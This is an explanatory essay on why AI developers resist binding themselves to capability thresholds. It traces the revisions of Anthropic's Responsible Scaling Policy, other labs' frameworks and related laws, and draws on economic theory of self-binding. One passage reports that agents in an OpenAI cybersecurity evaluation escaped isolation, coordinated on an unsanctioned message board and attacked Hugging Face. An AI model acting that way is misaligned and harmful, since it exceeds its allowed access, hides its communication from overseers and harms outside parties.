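# Why AI developers resist binding themselves in advance to capability thresholds

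## What a capability trigger is and when a policy binds

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level that exists. Their models are general-purpose, and the broad training that makes a model useful to a chemist or a programmer may also make it useful to somebody who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. Nobody can predict with much confidence how capable the next model will be, so developers run evaluations, which are tests, sometimes combined with other evidence, used to judge what a model can do. Since 2023 developers have tied some of their evaluations to capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon. A finding that a model has reached a threshold is a trigger if the developer agreed beforehand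 that some action would follow.

The action usually concerns safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model. Some control how people use the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitoring that catches people who get around them. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the model's trained refusals, so if the weights leak, the developer loses much of its other protection too.

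Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies available in August 2024 and found that every one had capability thresholds tied to security for the model weights and controls on release.

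### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these policies in 2023 and later led a rewriting of Anthropic's, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. Part of its appeal is that people who expect dangerous models soon can sign it alongside people who expect them never to arrive, because the commitment requires little more than running tests until a model can do X.

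Karnofsky's worked example concerns advice on weapons. It has a condition, a test, an action and a deadline, and it needs a judge, though he does not divide it up this way.

Karnofsky's condition is a model that can interactively coach a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the footnotes, the person probably has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one reference point. The same model might give a history graduate a 3 percent chance and a trained virologist a 15 percent chance, so whether it has crossed the threshold depends on which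 of them the drafter had in mind.

Nobody can directly test whether the condition holds, because that would mean giving novices a model and laboratory equipment and waiting to see whether they released a weapon. Developers have to use less direct tests. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a pathogen that does not spread between people. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, are sets of questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails them would probably not be much help with a weapon, but passing them does not show that it would be. Failure is informative only if the testers tried hard, because better prompting or further training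 can bring out abilities that a casual test misses.

So developers set the trigger early. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It aimed to set the test's threshold a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous capability. A model that narrowly stayed under the threshold at one test could then gain fourfold in effective compute before the next and still need about 1.5 times more to reach that capability.

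Karnofsky's commitment, which he writes "a company or regulator" might adopt, does not say who judges compliance. He treats that as a separate problem for boards, outside auditors and, in time, regulators. In practice the developer judges itself. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate and whether development and release should go ahead. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

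A developer whose model meets the condition may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot store the model this securely would have to delete it. There is little point in spending months training a model only to delete it, so the developer would probably have to pause training as soon as it saw warning signs.

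The safeguards must be ready when the capability arrives, whenever that is. Karnofsky pointed out that reliable resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, was an unsolved research problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular time. A developer can forecast when a model will reach the threshold and hire accordingly. But if the model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, the developer can keep its promise only by waiting, and the promise begins to cost serious money.

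### Four questions about bindingness

A binding commitment is a promise that its author cannot easily drop or rewrite when the condition arrives. Almost any promise is easy to keep while the threshold is far off. How hard it would be to escape once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold depends on who can change the text, how fast they can do it, what they would lose by changing it, and who can punish a breach.

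Whether a policy binds a company depends on whether anyone can enforce it and whether the company can amend it, because the company can escape a commitment by violating it or by rewriting it. Even a ruinous fine for violations won't hold a company to its policy if its board can amend the policy the evening before. A policy that nobody can amend still doesn't bind the company if nobody can enforce it.

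Statements that sound much alike come out very differently. Suppose the subject is a model that could coach a weapon-maker.

| Statement | Who can change it | How fast | Cost of changing it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: "We expect such a model next year" | The author | At once | Looking wrong | Nobody; a forecast can fail but its author cannot breach it |
| Plan: "We intend to have safeguards ready by then" | The author | At once | Some awkwardness with staff and partners | Nobody |
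| Revisable policy: "Our rule is no release without safeguards" | The body that the policy names, often the board | As fast as that body can meet | A procedure, perhaps a published explanation | The company, against its own staff |
| Public promise: "We will not release it without safeguards" | The author can retract it | At once | The trust of everyone who relied on it | Customers, employees, voters and the press, informally |
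| Contract: the same words, owed to a named party | Both parties together | As fast as the other party agrees | Whatever the other party asks | The other party, in court |
| Law: the same words, in a statute | The legislature | Usually months or years | A political fight | The state |

Most safety frameworks are both policies that instruct employees and public promises that invite outsiders to rely on them. The line between such promises and law is also somewhat blurred, because an attorney general may scrutinize what a company told the public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called its safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

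### Three real texts

In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, from Amazon to China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced together. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The fourth numbered paragraph has the strongest language. In it, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards "cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The full text is in AGORA's online archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

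Taken alone, that is a public pledge to stop, made by most of the industry's largest firms, but the rest of the document weakens it. The commitments are voluntary. Companies may change their approaches to paragraphs one to eight, which include the pledge to stop in paragraph four, as long as they give their reasons in public. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the text gives nobody the power to penalise a company that moves them.

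Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the revisable policies. The company describes it as a voluntary framework and a living document. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision does not necessarily weaken the policy, since many of the edits were small and some added constraints. The April 2026 version, for example, gave the Trust power to demand outside review of the company's risk reports.

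AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The developer still writes the framework and can change the thresholds at any time, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore requires developers to have a policy and obey its current version. Anthropic meets such laws with a separate compliance document, so its better-known policy may not be the text the state would enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws that cover safety frameworks.

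### A pledge that the board can rewrite

If a company announces that it will pause at threshold X, but its board can rewrite that policy at any time, has the company committed itself?

A capability policy that the board can change at will still binds people inside the company. A research director who wants to train past X must first persuade the board to allow it, which means an argument, a vote and a paper trail. The policy is a much weaker commitment to people outside the company, because the board can release the company from it whenever it likes. The board is restrained only by the embarrassment, resignations and loss of trust among regulators and customers that would follow. The pledge will hold if those consequences would hurt the company more than pausing, but pausing could be very damaging when rivals are close behind.

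Anthropic's policy contained a pause pledge, qualified by an escape clause about competitors, until the company removed the pledge in February 2026. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result, because many had read the pledge as binding and the company had not corrected them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. But some of the harm fell on the people who had relied on the pledge, and harm to them restrains the company only if it cares about them or they can penalize it. Williams and Freund were less troubled than others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely, and a company loses less trust by breaking a promise that informed readers did not expect it to keep.

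The case is not a perfect match, because no pause was due when Anthropic made the change. Dropping a pledge on the day it required a pause would look much worse and might do the company more harm. But a board that expects a pause can change the policy early, since the text alone allows it. So the company in the example has a policy and has made a promise, but neither is a binding commitment unless something outside the text makes rewriting the policy damaging. Small changes to the terms would alter this answer. If any weakening took effect only after six months' notice, the company would be bound for six months, which might be long enough to matter.

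Whether a policy is binding does not show how cautious a company is. Anthropic (2026) stated in its April update that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, so it may pause without having promised to. Another company could bind itself completely to a threshold that no model will ever reach.

Developers publicly describe the models they would consider dangerous, often in detail, but keep the power to revise how they would respond. Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The company also writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry at that level, and that the goals in its safety roadmap are not "hard commitments". OpenAI labelled its first framework a beta version, and Google DeepMind called its own exploratory.

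Reluctance to fix the terms extends beyond companies. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments would eventually need the force of regulation, but he thought it too early for governments to prescribe specific ones, because many of the tests and safeguards of the day could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He also warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. These remarks suggest that a developer might want to keep the power to revise its commitments because the tests and safeguards may prove flawed or because a commercial opportunity is at stake, and the same developer could easily have both reasons.

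## What developers promised and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, included a promise to stop. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much more than a search engine would. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could keep itself running and copy itself without human help.

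Anthropic promised in its policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety procedures for them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Anthropic's public announcement was milder, saying that the scheme "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work falls behind.

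Anthropic also wrote down what it would do if a test came back positive. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would apply them and keep training. If they weren't, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had, Anthropic would have to write new evaluations and amend the policy before resuming. Otherwise, it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put the required security in place. If a model had already passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and executives including the chief executive would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

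Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. When judging how much risk a model added, it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison, because the fact that those models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It thereby rejected an argument that it accepted in 2026. It reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then it would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

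### How the rules changed before the first trigger

Anthropic kept the pledge in version 2.0, released in October 2024, but reworded it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most of the changes concerned how the company would determine whether the pledge applied.

The biggest loosening was to the autonomy threshold. The 2023 text required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that passed the self-copying tasks. The 2024 text made the same result a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run more evaluations and speed up its preparations but would not have to apply the stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. That judgment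 may well be right, but Anthropic removed the automatic requirement before it had declared any model past the threshold.

Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. Under its first policy, the board approved specified evaluations. From 2024, the company instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but looser because outsiders can check whether a model passed a named test much more easily than whether an argument is sound. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer between the test and the danger because it thought evaluation science was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. It also moved full assessments from every three months to every six.

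Alongside the new version, Anthropic published a list of its lapses in the first year. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the testers had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the added risk minimal, and the lapses do look minor. More interestingly, in three of the four cases its remedy included changing the rule, and it concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility.

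The policy became stricter in some ways. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development and committed the company to written reports on capabilities and safeguards. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states.

Version 2.1 also removed a promise that Anthropic would soon have had to meet. Since 2023 the company had promised to define the evaluations for each level before it trained models at the level below, so it should have had ASL-4 evaluations ready before its first ASL-3 model. It now argued that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The first upgrade came less than two months later.

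Anthropic made a narrower change even closer to the deadline. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed the ASL-3 security standard, the rules for protecting a model's weights from theft. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's control. On 22 May Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

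Anthropic defended this change by arguing that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unfiltered advice about weapons, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the company lowered the standard eight days before it had to meet it. Readers cannot tell from the policy whether Anthropic did so to match the threat or because it was not ready to meet the original standard.

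The same episode is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did. To meet the ASL-3 rules, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters for users' requests and the model's answers. It applied them as a precaution, although it had not established that its models had crossed the threshold, and later described the cost to the business as reasonable. Because the safeguards were ready, it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

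### The rewriting of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, the lower of its two for automated AI research. It said this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite without the general pledge to pause. The announcement can hardly have prompted such a large rewrite in two weeks, but the difficulty of judging whether a model had reached a threshold lay behind both. Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone.

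Version 3.0 has a table of four capability thresholds. They cover AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams make novel ones, AI that could commit serious sabotage inside an organization that relies on it, and AI that automates research. For each threshold, Anthropic listed what it planned to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thought every frontier developer should do.

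For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry, because it expected its existing protections to satisfy both. For automated research, the two are far apart. Anthropic recommended that every developer at this threshold should have to make a strong case that not even teams backed by the most powerful states could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research institute. The controls would also have to hold against malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic had left such insiders out of its own standard nine months earlier.

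Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is a list of projects, none of which requires the company to stop training while it finishes them. It would fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI systems scan them for problems, check its models' behavior systematically, and get better at breaking its own filters. It would also publish reports on all of this.

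Anthropic moved what remained of its promise to delay into an appendix about competitors. It would delay if it had a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That delay would end once Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained the risk, or once it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, and its own safeguards were worse than theirs. Anthropic made no promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. That case may be common, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later in the year that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

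The company replaced the pledge with duties to disclose. It would publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade itself on them, and publish a risk report every three to six months. It would seek outside review if a report covered a highly capable model and left out information that a reader would need to judge it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that everything now depended on trust. He thought the reports, the roadmap and the sign-offs on big advances were the parts most likely to matter. The reports, at least, are harder to drop quietly than a pledge that has never applied, because anyone can notice a missing one.

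### Five versions in five months

Two of the four updates that followed moved thresholds. In May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. The February wording covered AI that could "significantly help" a team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than the Covid-19 pandemic. The May wording, which Anthropic has kept since, covers AI that could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon need only be as destructive as Covid-19. The change reduced the harm required but increased the ability required, so a model that helped a team a great deal without replacing the specialist would have met the February wording but might not meet the present one.

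The threshold for automated AI research changed more often than any other, and it is the one that Anthropic would declare met in November.

| Version | What Anthropic would treat as dangerous ability in AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 (an early guess) | Stolen weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI program |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A system could significantly advance AI development |
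| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as gains in overall AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |

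Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. Under the July wording, the baseline is also the fastest extended progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, so a brief spurt would not count. But the word "expects" allows the company to declare the threshold met before the progress shows up in its results.

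Version 3.4 also changed Anthropic's promises about its risk reports. Since February, it had promised to share complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it promised to share them with at least 200 employees and, in return, to mark where it had cut material from the public version.

### What other developers put in writing

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic considers both broadly similar to its own policy. The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025 had the same basic parts as Anthropic's policy, and two of them included escape clauses about rivals well before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

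The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level, which is close to Anthropic's old pledge. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

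In February 2025, Google DeepMind presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, saying they would do society little good unless other developers adopted them. It also warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. A year later, Anthropic used two columns to make much the same distinction between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

Meta had the plainest wording on stopping development. In its February 2025 framework, it promised not to release a model that reached its "high" threshold until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But the critical threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so a model that gave attackers no more help than they could already get from a rival's model might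 never reach it.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, safety concerns have grown since the incident.

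In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. It gave safety and security work as the reason, according to Anews, which reported no length, exceptions or capability threshold for the pause. Pausing testing is unusual because if-then commitments depend on frequent tests, and their drafters usually treat testing as the safe part. After July, OpenAI had reason to see testing differently, because the break-in had happened during an evaluation.

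In late November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for the industry to adopt common limits.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

In November, Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, in the prospectus US law required for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed the wording through three drafts. On 26 October Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In an amended version, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had done so, on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

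The evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

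Using more recent data, METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, the estimate could not settle whether the true figure was above two. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the report and the policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

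Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the eve of the share sale. This was the table row for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page on 12 November. But a week earlier, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

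Activation committed Anthropic to the projects listed in its own column, some of which it had started months before. It had launched its security research projects by April. On 6 October, three months ahead of its target, it finished building an automated system for attacking its filters, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company tested the system against what outside hackers had found in its bug bounties, programs that pay people for reporting weaknesses. The stricter column, which included security against powerful states, remained a recommendation. The appendix on competitors could have called for a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its rivals were safer.

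The pledge Anthropic dropped in February might have had more effect here. It covered training as well as release, so if the company had expected its next model to cross a threshold, it would have needed the safeguards for that threshold before training the model. Under the July 2026 text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could let training begin in November as planned if they found the risks acceptable.

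### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" and was not responding to any particular incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would use the time to protect the new model's weights better and to improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave as its developers intend. Amodei added that the delay would continue if the improvements were not good enough by January.

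The delay does not apply to small-scale research inside the company, which continues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, reports that over the preceding months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The company had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was reviewing its training data and practice environments and trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help build its successors.

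Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, says the halt will end when Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. Neither that condition nor the test for January includes a number, and the company will decide when it has met them. The halt may have done Anthropic little harm at first, since it had updated its top models, Mythos and Fable, only weeks before, though Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

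Anthropic did all this while its chief executive still opposed pauses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argued that developers should slow down enough to stay safe. He considered six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A month earlier, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the first prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. By his reading, the company did more in November than it had told investors in October to expect.

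Anthropic's reasons for doing so are harder to know. The company had just told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had published a statement, signed by Nobel laureates among others, condemning Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. Anthropic also wanted Congress to pass rules much like the steps it was taking. Google, which faced no such delay, had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

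Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day Amodei published his essay. They had begun trading on 19 November, and before the essay the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. The rise is weak evidence that investors like caution, because the essay also contained good news about the business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, to improve security, and that Claude had made this much faster. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day.

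## What a binding promise gains

When Anthropic delayed its training run in November 2026, it used a freedom it had deliberately kept. A company that must pause has fewer options than one that may, but it can still be better off, because other people act on what they expect it to do and the people who run it may want something different later. Having more options would always be better for a company whose choices affected nobody else and whose judgment never wavered.

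The economist Thomas Schelling explained why being free to concede can weaken a negotiator, since the other side may then expect a concession. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates it with the sale of a house.

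A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces that he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still rather pay $18,000 than walk away. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001 in all, so he would walk away, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

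The size of the bet matters because a buyer who stood to lose only $2,000 would still pay up to $18,000. The seller also has to know about the bet, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The third party has to be hard to reach, because otherwise the seller can pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A company whose board can rewrite its policy is like a buyer who can cancel the bet himself.

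### Threats and promises

Schelling was most interested in threats that the person making them would rather not carry out, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union has to strike only if the threat fails, and by then striking would only hurt both sides, so both will look for a way to avoid it. The union therefore has to convince the employer beforehand that the union will be unable to back down.

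He therefore advised making threats that leave as little as possible to judgment and concern acts that everybody can see, even if that makes them somewhat arbitrary. Any visible loophole weakens a threat. Small steps are more believable than one drastic step, so a government that gives foreign aid will have more success threatening to trim it for each small misuse than threatening to end it at some critical point. By this standard, a promise to stop everything at one capability threshold is hard to believe, especially if the company itself judges whether it has reached the threshold.

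A binding promise reassures somebody who has to act first. Schelling pointed out that the legal "right" to be sued helps corporations borrow, because few people would lend to a company they could not sue. He also imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but needs a convincing promise that the victim won't talk. Both would be better off if the victim could give up the freedom to talk.

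Developers with safety policies are mostly making promises of this sort. They ask governments, employees and customers to trust them now in return for restraint later.

### A later self who disagrees

People also bind themselves when nobody else is involved. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He showed that people can count on this only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same to them in 1956 as in 1957. He supposed that most people are born giving extra weight to whatever is close in time.

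Suppose a manager counts this month's costs and benefits at full value and all later ones at half. A safety project will cost 6 in June and bring benefits of 10 in July. In January the manager counts the cost as 3 and the benefits as 5, and plans to do it. In June the cost counts as 6 and the benefits still count as 5, so the manager puts it off, although nothing unexpected has happened.

Strotz described two ways to deal with this. People can bind themselves, such as by "contriving a penalty" for their future selves, or they can plan only what they know they will actually do. Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities, because uncertainty makes it worth giving something up to keep options open. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite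 was closer to the second strategy, since the company replaced a pledge it no longer expected to keep with goals it thought it could reach.

The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Verbeek (2007) considers a harder version, in which Ulysses keeps his reason but knows that his preferences will change. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, he would be right to give in once they change, because that is what he would then most want. The social theorist Jon Elster concluded that such a person needs a commitment device like the rope. The objection is that having made a decision can itself be a reason to stick to it. If so, a company that took its word seriously might keep some promises that its interests alone would lead it to break.

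Elster later came to doubt that political self-binding was common. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". He found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding, and he noted that Ulysses restrained others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. A safety policy may likewise be a way for some people at a company to restrain their colleagues and successors. Karnofsky has written that such policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, and that nobody yet knows enough to write one that would work in a company where nobody cared.

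### Houses on the flood plain

Even a planner with steady preferences and good intentions may need to be bound. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want people to build on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, the government's best course is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build. If the government could convincingly refuse to protect the houses, sensible people would not build there, and the government would not need to pay for dams and levees.

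They found the same problem in patents. Once somebody has invented a product, it is most efficient to let everybody copy it, but a government that always did so would discourage inventors. A plan is called time-inconsistent when it is best for the planner at the time he makes it but no longer best for him when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz's consumer has this problem because the weight he gives to the present and the future shifts. The government has it because other people act on what they expect the government to do.

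Kydland and Prescott therefore favored rules over discretion, the freedom to decide case by case. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everybody could see when a policymaker broke one, and slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, can change as soon as the company publishes a new version.

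Customers and investors could easily come to expect that an AI developer will never pause. They would then build businesses that depend on its next model, which would make a pause more damaging and harder to carry out. Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause was a way to prevent some of this dependence.

### A promise with numbers

Suppose trust is worth 5 to a developer today, because regulators would give it more freedom and careful researchers would be more willing to join it. In return, the developer promises to pause at a capability threshold if its safeguards are not ready. It will lose 8 if it pauses and 3 if it breaks its promise.

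When the pause comes due, the developer has already benefited from outsiders' trust, so it compares only the two losses. It breaks its word because doing so loses 3, while pausing would lose 8. Outsiders can predict this, so they never trust it. The developer would have been happy to gain 5 and later lose 3, but nobody will trust it on those terms.

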